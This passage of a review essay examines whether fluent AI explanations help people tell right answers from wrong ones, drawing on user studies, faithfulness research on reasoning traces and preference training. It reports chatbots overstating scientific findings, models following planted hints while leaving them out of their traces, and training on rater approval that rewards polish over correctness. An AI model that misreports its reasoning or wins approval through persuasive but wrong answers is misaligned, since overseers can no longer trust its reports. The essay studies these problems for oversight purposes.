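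People who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the questions. The gain was largest for biomedical research articles, at 14.6 points, and smaller for finance (5.5) and law (3.5). People did worse when they couldn't look back at the text, but the simplified versions still helped by about the same amount. Readers also rated the simplified texts a third of a point easier on a five-point scale.

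In this study, ease and comprehension rose together. In the simple view of reading, replacing words that readers don't know raises C (linguistic comprehension). The gain was largest where specialist vocabulary is likely to be the main obstacle.

Simplifying a text is different from polishing it. A medical paper can be beautifully written and still baffle most people, and a sentence made up entirely of short words can read awkwardly. In the tank explanation, replacing "the residual volume" with "the 80 litres that are left" helps the reader picture the water, but only smoothing the sentence's rhythm does not.

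Guidroz and colleagues tested whether people understood what a text stated, without asking them to find errors in it. Better comprehension should help people find errors, but easier science articles have also made laypeople more willing to agree with the claims and less inclined to consult an expert. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to plant errors in both the original and the simplified texts and count how many errors readers accept in each version.

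Easier wording can also change the claim. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that six of ten models systematically overstated the findings in an analysis of 4,900 chatbot summaries of scientific texts. A typical change turned "was effective in this study" into "is effective". The chatbots exaggerated more often when the researchers asked them to be more accurate. A reader can fully understand the simpler sentence and still believe something the research did not establish. If raters are to judge simplified explanations, someone first has to compare each claim with the original.

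## Do explanations help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones?

Adding an explanation to a bare answer gives readers new reasons, whereas rewording an existing explanation does not. Those reasons might help readers catch a mistake, or might simply persuade them to accept the answer. To find out which, researchers show one group only the AI's answers and another group the answers with explanations, then compare how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. In most of these experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but in one they helped people a great deal.

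### Eight exam problems

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues compares more kinds of explanation than most studies do. Each participant judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, half of which the model had got wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, so someone who accepted every answer would have earned only half of the possible bonus.

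Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, and a third saw another model's summary of the trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation, which was a model's argument that the answer was right. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and then reasons it might be wrong.

Palod and colleagues report the share of right answers that people accepted (H) and the share of accepted answers that were right (P). Because half of all the answers were right, P = H/(H + F), where F is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Rearranging this gives

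F = H × (1 − P)/P

For the group with no explanation, H was 60.9% and P was 53.3%, so F was 0.609 × 0.467/0.533, or about 53.4%. Discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) follow from H and F.

| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.9% | 53.4% | 0.19 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| **Reasoning trace** | 76.0% | 55.3% | 0.57 | −0.42 | 41.9% |
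| **Summary of trace** | 64.6% | 52.0% | 0.32 | −0.21 | 43.6% |
| **One-sided explanation** | 75.0% | 58.5% | 0.46 | −0.44 | 43.9% |
| **Two-sided explanation** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

(The last column is the researchers' own figure for "false trust". It differs from 1 − P by up to a point, because their tables don't quite agree with each other.)

The one-sided explanation made people accept more answers, but it also seems to have made them somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper's abstract, by contrast, calls reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative". With the explanation, acceptance rose from about 61% to 75% for right answers and from about 53% to 58% for wrong ones. If the explanation had only made people readier to accept answers, leaving d′ at 0.19, the same rise to 75% for right answers would have come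 with a rise to about 69% for wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest in the group with no explanation.

Palod and colleagues based their conclusion on which explanations led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The two-sided explanation did this most clearly in the acceptance rates they emphasise. This is a sensible criterion, but it depends on people's overall readiness to accept answers as well as on discrimination. An explanation can improve discrimination and still fail if it makes people much readier to accept. Measured by d′, the raw reasoning trace did about as well as the two-sided explanation.

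None of these differences is reliable. With 25 people in a group, each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the two-sided explanation prevented six or seven acceptances of a wrong answer. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in d′ from the one-sided explanation would run from about −0.24 to 0.77. The real interval is probably wider, because each person made eight of the judgements. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether one-sided explanations are informative.

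The benefit of an explanation also seemed to depend on what people already knew. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, their verdicts were right 47% of the time with no explanation, 51% with a one-sided explanation, 57% with a two-sided one and 59% with a reasoning trace. When they said they knew the answer at once, they did best with no explanation (80%) and worst with a two-sided one (62%). There were probably few such cases, but reading possible objections could well make someone who is right doubt their answer.

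People who found a trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly, while people who found it unhelpful accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Helpfulness ratings therefore seem to be a poor measure of whether a trace helps people judge answers. But participants gave the rating after their verdict, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

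### Arguments on both sides

Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided one lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 12 points and of right answers by about 7. Most of this change came from people becoming less inclined to accept answers in general (the bias measure c moved from −0.44 to −0.19). Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose only from 0.46 to 0.54.

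An earlier experiment shows the same pattern more starkly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements meant to fool each other. ChatGPT judged the claims using passages from Wikipedia and was right 78% of the time.

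| | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim only** | 61% | 49% |
| **One-sided explanation** | 87% | 35% |
| **Two-sided explanation** | 73% | 56% |
| **Wikipedia passages** | 79% | 54% |

Two-sided explanations made people much less inclined to agree with ChatGPT than one-sided ones did (c moved from −0.76 to −0.23), but not noticeably better at telling when it was wrong (d′ was about 0.74 with one-sided explanations and 0.76 with two-sided ones). These figures count agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict as acceptance.

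Whether that is worth having depends on how often the AI is right. In the data from Si and colleagues, a two-sided explanation gained 21 points of accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong and lost 14 when it was right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the gain outweighs the loss when

21 × (1 − *p*) > 14 × *p*

which means when *p* is below 60%. The figures from Palod and colleagues put the threshold at about 61%, close to the same place. Their AI was right half the time, so two-sided explanations came out ahead, whereas ChatGPT's 78% was high enough for one-sided explanations to give better accuracy overall. A developer might still prefer two-sided explanations for a more accurate system, because accepting a wrong answer often does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does twice as much harm, the threshold in the data from Si and colleagues rises to 75%.

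Acceptance was lower partly because the two-sided explanations in that experiment came without an overall verdict, so readers had to choose a side themselves. In about 42% of the reasons they gave, readers compared the strength of the two arguments. In another 27%, both arguments supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to make a case for the other one. One reader complained that the supporting argument was "trying too hard".

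Readers in the experiment by Palod and colleagues saw the AI's answer, so the arguments against it must have worked differently. People tend to assume they understand a text until they notice a problem, and a list of objections gives them problems to consider. In the paper's printed example, the answer is right and the objections are all hypothetical, such as that someone might get −1 instead of 1 in one step. A reader could see that none of them identifies an actual mistake. If objections to wrong answers identify actual mistakes more often, that difference would help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but a single example can't establish this.

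Readers sometimes can't tell from the arguments alone which one is right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT argued for the claim by repeating that he ranked third, and against it by giving his true rank, fifth. Both arguments are equally easy to read, and only someone who knows or looks up his rank can tell which is right.

### Explanations and sources

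In that experiment, people shown Wikipedia passages had a higher d′ (about 0.91) than people shown either kind of explanation, but they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people shown a one-sided explanation. A fifth group saw both the passages and a one-sided explanation, and did about as well (0.95) as the group with passages alone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an imaginary AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

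| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| **Explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| **Sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| **Both** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Theta's wrong answers therefore tended to match what people already believed.

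Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as they did in the exam experiment. The increase was again larger for right answers (11 points, compared with 5 for wrong ones), but Kim and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the two increases. Sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and this difference was significant.

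The ratings of explanations are more worrying for oversight. People rated how well Theta's explanations justified its answers on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question about 71% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%. A developer could learn from these ratings that people like explanations, but not which explanations defend a wrong answer.

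Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking probably helped, although people who click may be more careful to begin with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people who said they relied more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less made more use of the evidence.

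### Shapes and arguments

The type of task can matter more than whether people get an explanation. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on visual puzzles and one on logical reasoning, all with university students. The paradox is that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

In the first experiment, 27 students worked on puzzles where they had to find the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer, but didn't rise further after the explanation (49%). Confidence stayed flat until the explanation appeared, then rose slightly. Some of the explanations were coloured maps of the image instead of prose, so this result isn't only about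 writing.

The second experiment put 100 students into five groups of 20, with an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students who read prose explanations chose the AI's answer 84% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer only 16% of the time, the lowest rate of any group. Students who saw how much probability the AI gave each option found the correct answer 38% of the time. In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues say these differences between kinds of support were not statistically significant. Finding the correct answer was also hard when the AI was wrong, because a student had to reject the AI's answer and then solve the puzzle, and students without AI help solved only 25% of the puzzles.

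The third experiment used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, which ask people to analyse a short argument. Eighty students took part, and the AI was again right 60% of the time.

| | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| **AI explanation** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| **Expert explanation** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
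| **Probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here, students who read the AI's explanations agreed with more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were 12.5 points more accurate than the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fluent explanations merely persuade, since persuasion alone would have made wrong answers harder to correct.

An LSAT question includes everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an explanation against the argument and see whether it misstates a premise. To do the same with a puzzle, the reader has to turn sentences about rows and shapes back into pictures. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that this difference matters, but they point out that the experiments differed in AI model and explanation quality too, so the type of task may not be the whole reason for the different results.

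Surprisingly, the AI's explanations beat the experts'. One possible reason is length. In an earlier LSAT experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), expert explanations had at most two sentences, and the researchers wrote a logical argument for every wrong option. A short argument carefully written for a wrong answer gives readers less to find fault with than the muddled explanation a model produces when it gets a question wrong. If the experts' explanations in the newer experiment were similar, they were hard for readers to judge and don't fairly represent expert writing.

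The paper's abstract describes ratings of trust and clarity as poor predictors of performance. Yet in both experiments that compared groups, the kind of support that students rated clearest and most trustworthy also led to the highest accuracy, which was probabilities for the puzzles and AI explanations for the LSAT. Ratings may be a fair guide to which kind of explanation suits a task but useless for telling which answers are right, as they were with Theta.

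### When persuasion adds nothing

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested roughly whether explanations that a model writes to persuade win over more people than plain ones, and found that they did not. If polish wins people over, the persuasive explanations should have won over more.

Researchers gave 320 people a table of facts about a person. Half the participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, and half whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the instructions GPT-4o received. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The three kinds of explanation were similar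 in length and reading difficulty, so neither length nor difficulty is likely to account for differences in their effects.

More persuasive explanations did not make people follow the AI more or become less accurate. The researchers had registered both predictions in advance, expecting accuracy to fall because people would follow the AI more. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but adding persuasion brought no further increase, and with extreme persuasion the effect tapered off. People also took longest to decide after reading the extreme versions, perhaps because the language made them hesitate.

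In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow it than people who also saw an explanation.

The neutral explanations raised reliance the most, even though they contained no persuasive language. This is a serious problem for the simple account that people accept an answer because its explanation is well written, and accept it more when the language is more persuasive. The neutral explanations also gave people few if any new facts, because the table already contained the same details about the student or the adult. Apparently it was enough for the AI to give some reasons, or perhaps just some text. An experiment could separate these possibilities by including an explanation that only restates the prediction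 at length.

A more modest account is still possible, because the experiment didn't separate polish from persuasiveness. GPT-4o writes smooth prose even when it is being neutral, so all three kinds of explanation were probably polished. The experiment therefore compared polished text with no text, and with polished text that also exaggerates. It had no halting version like the one for the tank problem. The exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme explanations may also have put some readers off and hidden any benefit of more moderate persuasion. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. Raters seldom get this feedback, which gave participants some chance to discover that a confident explanation meant little.

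### What the reader can check

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy. This theory fits many of these results. An explanation can help readers verify an LSAT answer because they have the argument in front of them. A claim about Joe Torre's ranking is harder to verify because an explanation can only repeat a figure the reader can't check. The exam problems fall somewhere between, which may be why long traces with detailed working gave a higher d′ than short summaries.

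Being able to check an answer only helps if people do it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) examines when people make the effort. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) cite that research as showing that people rely less on wrong predictions when explanations are less difficult. Clear writing can therefore help a reader who is willing to check, by making each step easier to follow.

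AI arguments can sway people even on questions they know something about. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were, a subject on which nearly everyone has some knowledge. The ratings shifted when people read AI arguments for an answer, against it, or both. Plausibility is a looser standard than truth, so people were probably easier to sway than they would be in arithmetic.

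Some wrong explanations contradict themselves. Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then stated that Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so these three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, contradictions were the most common reason readers of a one-sided explanation rejected a wrong verdict (41% of those cases).

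The 70% is still discouraging, because most people accepted the answer even though the two population figures were in the same paragraph, much as students in 1982 missed contradictions between neighbouring sentences. A more capable model would contradict itself less often, so readers would lose this clue to wrong answers, along with clumsy wording.

Zhu and colleagues tried to make mistakes easier to spot. They measured how accurately AI raters judged answers after reading the explanations, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy or hard to judge without an explanation. They first had a model rewrite explanations of school arithmetic problems in a numbered, professional or simplified style. All three styles lowered the score, by 0.015 to 0.080, and the simplified style lowered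 it most. The score rose by 0.027 to 0.083 when the model then compared each explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, these comparisons didn't reliably raise the score. It rose consistently only when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones.

The raters in those tests were AI models, which may not respond to style as people do. In a small check with 19 students, explanations of harder mathematics problems made no clear difference. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one. They had passed a mathematics test to take part and could often work out the answer themselves. AI raters that had to reply without showing any working improved from 55% to 85% with an explanation, presumably because it supplied the missing working.

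The polished wrong rationale about the tank gives a reader very little to check. "The gain matches the loss" contains no numbers, and it is true of the percentages. If the model had to write out the litres, it could reach the same wrong answer only by stating that 20% of 80 is 20, or that 80 plus 16 is 100. Either statement could be just as polished, but a reader who can do the sum could see that it is false.

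## Does a readable explanation show how the model reached its answer?

Writing out the litres lets a reader check the answer about the tank, but it doesn't show whether the model got 96 by working with litres. The explanation can be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful (reporting what led the model to its answer).

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds a third quality, utility: whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. The litres explanation is useful to anyone who wants to know how much water is left, even if it is unfaithful. Someone who wants to know how the model will handle other percentage problems needs a faithful explanation, because a model that only memorized 96 may fail when the numbers change.

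### Notes on a whiteboard

Models often answer more accurately when they write a reasoning trace first, but the trace doesn't necessarily describe how they got the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an analogy in *State over Tokens*. A person has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but loses all memory of the work every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person needs the words on the board to reach the solution, but those words leave out whatever the person worked out mentally, and they may be in a private code. A language model is in a similar position because it writes a word or part of a word at a time and has only the text so far to build on.

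Suppose a model's trace for the tank problem reads "100, 80, 96". The model may have needed the 80 to get to 96, but the trace doesn't show whether it added 16 or multiplied by 1.2. The numbers also might not mean what they seem to. Levy and colleagues describe a program that adds 10 to every intermediate result it writes down and subtracts 10 when it uses the result. It would write "90" for the 80 litres and still get the right answer.

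This shows that a trace can be useful without being faithful, but not how often that happens. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which researchers added a hint to a question, such as that an expert thinks the answer is B. Models often followed such hints without mentioning them in their traces, so a reader would find an argument for B and no sign of the hint. The paper also cites work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer. So *State over Tokens* goes too far when it says flatly that traces are not faithful explanations.

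### Deleting a sentence

Even if a trace leaves nothing out, readers may misjudge which parts of it mattered. Levy and colleagues tested this in the experiment where people did barely better than guessing.

They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 simple arithmetic problems, which gave them 30 traces. To find out whether one sentence in a trace depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest of the text up to that point, and had the model write the later sentence again. They switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so that only the deletion could change the result. (They never deleted the sentence just before the one they were testing, because the model would simply have written it again.)

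Another AI model scored how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning. A score of 2 or less out of 10 meant that the later sentence depended on the deleted one, and a score of 8 or more meant that it didn't. The researchers left out cases in between. They then wrote 50 questions, each listing four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had affected the later sentence.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his total weekly distance. Participants had to say which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters."

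| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| **A** | "James is doing sprints, right?" |
| **B** | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| **C** | "let me break this down step by step" |
| **D** | "First, let's understand the components here" |

They also got the hint that without the right sentence, the model would have started its next one with "So first, maybe I should find". The answer is C. Without it, the model started planning what to find instead of listing the facts. B is the obvious choice because it is the only option that mentions the 60 metres, but the model could still get that length from the original question.

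Eighty graduates answered all 50 questions, with bonuses for the best scores. They averaged 29.3%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the highest score was 48%. Neither a scientific or technical background nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right.

Participants weren't choosing at random, though. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them picked the same sentence. That sentence was the right one in only 40% of cases, or 10 of the 25. (The abstract of the August 2025 version gives 42%, but no whole number of questions out of 25 makes 42%.)

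The average also combines very different scores, 37.8% on DeepSeek's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. In Qwen's traces, people apparently tended to pick sentences that made no difference. There were only about 25 questions per model, so the gap may be due more to the particular questions than to the models.

### Is the test fair?

The sprint question isn't a fair test of whether people understand the text, because it asks what the model would have written if a sentence had been missing. Readers rarely have any reason to think about that. Someone who picks B has still correctly seen which sentence supplies the fact.

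Some of the answers were close to impossible to work out by reading alone. In one trace, DeepSeek calculates the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model began to state its conclusion instead of questioning it. Most participants thought the question depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price.

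Deletion can also miss sentences that the model used. The model may have taken the 60 metres from B, but because the question also gives that figure, it could still reach the same answer after B was deleted.

Deleting a sentence may change the next sentence without changing the final answer. Deleting C, for example, may have changed only the order in which the model presented its points. The researchers also didn't try the test on text written by people. Readers might be just as bad at guessing how a colleague's draft would have continued without its second sentence, so the result is weak support for the paper's suggestion that models use language in a way foreign to us.

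The test is a fairer check of the claim that people can see how a model works by reading its trace. To do that, they would need to know which sentences the model relied on, and the readers in this test mostly didn't know.

Du and colleagues measured the importance of a step without deleting anything. They stopped a trace at a given point, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. If V is that share before a step and Q is the share after it, then the importance of the step is

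A = Q − V

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, first in how it had set up the problem and later in the coordinates of a point. The two sentences look equally important on the page, but the first didn't change the share. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to 94%, so A was 0.42.

Du and colleagues then asked AI judges, rather than people, to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable judges beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise would allow. Training a judge for the task helped a lot on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on those that ended in a right one. So the text contains some information about which steps mattered. The larger gain on wrong answers is mildly encouraging for oversight, since those are the answers a reviewer most needs to diagnose.

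Their results also suggest that Levy and colleagues gave their readers a difficult task. In the small Qwen models that Du and colleagues studied, traces for easy problems were less likely to contain any step that clearly changed the outcome. Levy and colleagues took their 15 problems from GSM8K, one of the easy sets. People might do better on harder problems, where more depends on particular steps. Even on easy problems, though, the trace as a whole may affect the answer. If a model can reach the answer by many written routes, no single step will look important, but the model may still need to write out one of those routes.

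### Clear to people, useful to models

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what people find clear with what helps a model learn. They used questions about which events happened at the same time, each with a set of facts to answer it from, and four kinds of trace:

- DeepSeek-R1's own traces
- another model's summaries of them
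- post-hoc explanations based on them
- correct traces that an ordinary computer program had put together from the relevant facts

Researchers trained four small language models on each kind of trace, paired with correct answers. Separately, 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

| | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 traces** | 3.46 | 4.65 |
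| **Summaries** | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| **Post-hoc explanations** | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| **Program's traces** | 4.84 | 2.31 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably averages, since the median of whole-number ratings can't be 4.84.)

Three of the four models became most accurate when trained on the R1 traces, even though these were the hardest to follow. The program's traces were the easiest to follow but among the least useful for training. The cause may be content rather than clarity, since R1's traces are long and may contain more for a model to learn from, while the program's traces do little more than pick out the relevant facts.

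Another result matters more for oversight. People rated whether the reasoning helped them understand "why the model acted or concluded the way it did", and the program's traces got the highest score, 4.86. But no language model had produced those traces, so they couldn't have shown how one reached its answer. People evidently assumed that clear steps to the answer were the steps the model had taken. Participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues seem to have made the same mistake about another model's post-hoc rationales. Both studies relied on ratings, and neither tested whether people could say anything correct about how the model worked.

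### Feeling that one understands the model

Before chatbots became common, researchers had noticed the gap between how well people feel they understand and how well they do when tested. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues asked people without technical training to imagine lending money through a website. An AI system predicted how likely each borrower was to miss a payment. Participants saw 16 loan requests, with shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the predicted risk.

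Suppose the average predicted risk is 30% and one borrower's is 45%. The shading might show that a bad credit record added 20 points and a degree took off 5, which accounts for the whole difference. But the system combined 100 decision trees, in which the effect of one fact can depend on the others, so the same record might add only 5 points for somebody else. A reader who sees only this borrower's explanation could easily conclude that a bad credit record adds 20 points for everyone.

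The researchers studied 40 people in moderated sessions and another 107 online. Participants rated their own understanding lower when the researchers examined their grasp of how the system behaved in general. This is the illusion of explanatory depth, applied to an AI system instead of a zip or a lock. The shaded tables had no polished prose, so the illusion doesn't require good writing.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explained how prediction systems worked, such as a picture of a circuit board with the suspicious area highlighted. Everyone saw each chart both with and without a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. After each viewing, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood how the system worked and how much they trusted its prediction.

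With the explanations, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People whose perceived understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust. In a statistical model of this link, each extra point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 points of trust. The 0.351-point rise in perceived understanding therefore corresponds to 0.239 points of trust, nearly all of the 0.255-point rise.

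This fits the idea that people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood the system. But the researchers didn't vary perceived understanding separately, and each person rated both understanding and trust for the same chart, so anything that made people view the system more favourably could have raised both ratings.

The study did not test what people actually understood. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have taught people something or only created an illusion of understanding, and they leave objective tests to later work. An illusion is hard to dismiss because people spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They must have skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart.

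Some of the text also promoted the system. The researchers had asked the model to end by explaining how the chart helps real users and to include any improvements in accuracy, so the explanation of the circuit board ended by reporting that such highlighting had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That may be a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system works.

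A text like this can also be wrong because the chart misrepresents the prediction system or the language model misreads the chart. A reader can find the text clear without having checked for either error.

### What a rater can certify

If a rater finds a trace clear, someone with similar knowledge probably will too. The rater can also check whether the steps support the answer. That is often enough, because a person who only needs to know how much water is in the tank doesn't need to know how the model worked it out.

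The rater can't confirm that the trace mentions everything that influenced the answer, or that the model relied on the steps that look most important. The trace can still be useful for what it does mention. For example, a rater has good reason to be suspicious if the stated reason for choosing B is that an expert thinks so. Finding no mention of the expert is only weak reassurance, because models often leave such hints out.

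To find out more, a researcher has to experiment on the model. In the tank problem, they could change "80 litres" to "70 litres" in the trace and let the model continue from there. A model that relies on the written number should add 20% of 70 and get 84. If it still gets 96, it may have got the answer some other way, or it may have corrected the altered number.

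## What happens when models are trained on raters' approval?

When a developer trains a model on raters' judgments, a bias in those judgments can affect every answer the model writes afterwards. If raters over-trust polished answers, the model can get their approval by making its answers more polished.

### From choices to scores

In preference training, raters compare two answers and choose one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the language model from changing too much.

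If r(A) is the score of output A, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The reward model learns its scores from the raters' choices. For each comparison, the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen output 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties.

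Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A high score means raters would probably prefer the output to others, not that the output is right. The formula also doesn't include raters' reasons for their preferences.

### When polish outweighs correctness

Suppose raters' choices between the four rationales about the tank fit a score with two parts:

r = a × k + b × s

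Here k is 1 for a correct rationale and 0 for a wrong one, and s is 1 for a polished rationale and 0 for a halting one. If a is 1 and b is 1.5, the scores are:

| | Polished | Halting |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Correct** | 2.5 | 1 |

These raters value correctness, and when both rationales are polished, they choose the correct one 73% of the time. But they prefer the polished wrong rationale to the halting correct one 62% of the time, because it scores 0.5 higher. The polished wrong rationale wins more often than not whenever b, the weight on polish, is greater than a, the weight on correctness. If a were 2, it would win only 38% of the time.

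The value of a depends on what raters can check as well as what they want. Raters who can't do the arithmetic may want a correct answer as much as anyone, but their choices won't reflect that preference. If a fell to 0, raters would choose the polished wrong rationale over the halting correct one 82% of the time.

Rewarding polish does no harm when a model can solve the problem, because the model gets the highest score by being both correct and polished. But if it can't solve the problem, it can still gain 1.5 points by writing better, so training could raise approval on hard questions without making more answers correct.

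### What goes into a quality score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which mistakes affect raters' overall scores. One group of crowd workers rated AI outputs from 1 to 5 for quality, while another marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. A refusal to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less. (Errors of grammar and spelling were too rare to have a measurable effect, so this part of the study says little about polish.)

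The researchers then instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and they marked the errors in a subset of the outputs. Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive outputs. Quality scores also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68. Better answers may sound more assertive, which could explain part of this correlation, but the missed errors are harder to explain that way. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks were not strictly unbiased.

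Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models in the study at the same level of quality. That fits the idea that training on approval increases assertiveness, but a single model could differ for many other reasons.

Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, come closer to testing the effect of polish. They gave answers with deliberate flaws to crowd workers, experts and AI judges, who rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical errors. As with the awkward translations, the result depends on how bad each flaw was.

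Asking raters to score accuracy separately doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question, which made it irrelevant but no less factually accurate. Raters still marked more factual errors in it, apparently because they had already decided it was bad.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report the same confusion between criteria in *Plausibility as Failure*. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The evaluators mixed up correctness with depth, for example, and often treated length and the number of references as signs of quality. One chatbot answered a question about bus passengers' rights in 1,551 words and another in 386, and the evaluators did not always object to the longer answer's padding or weak references.

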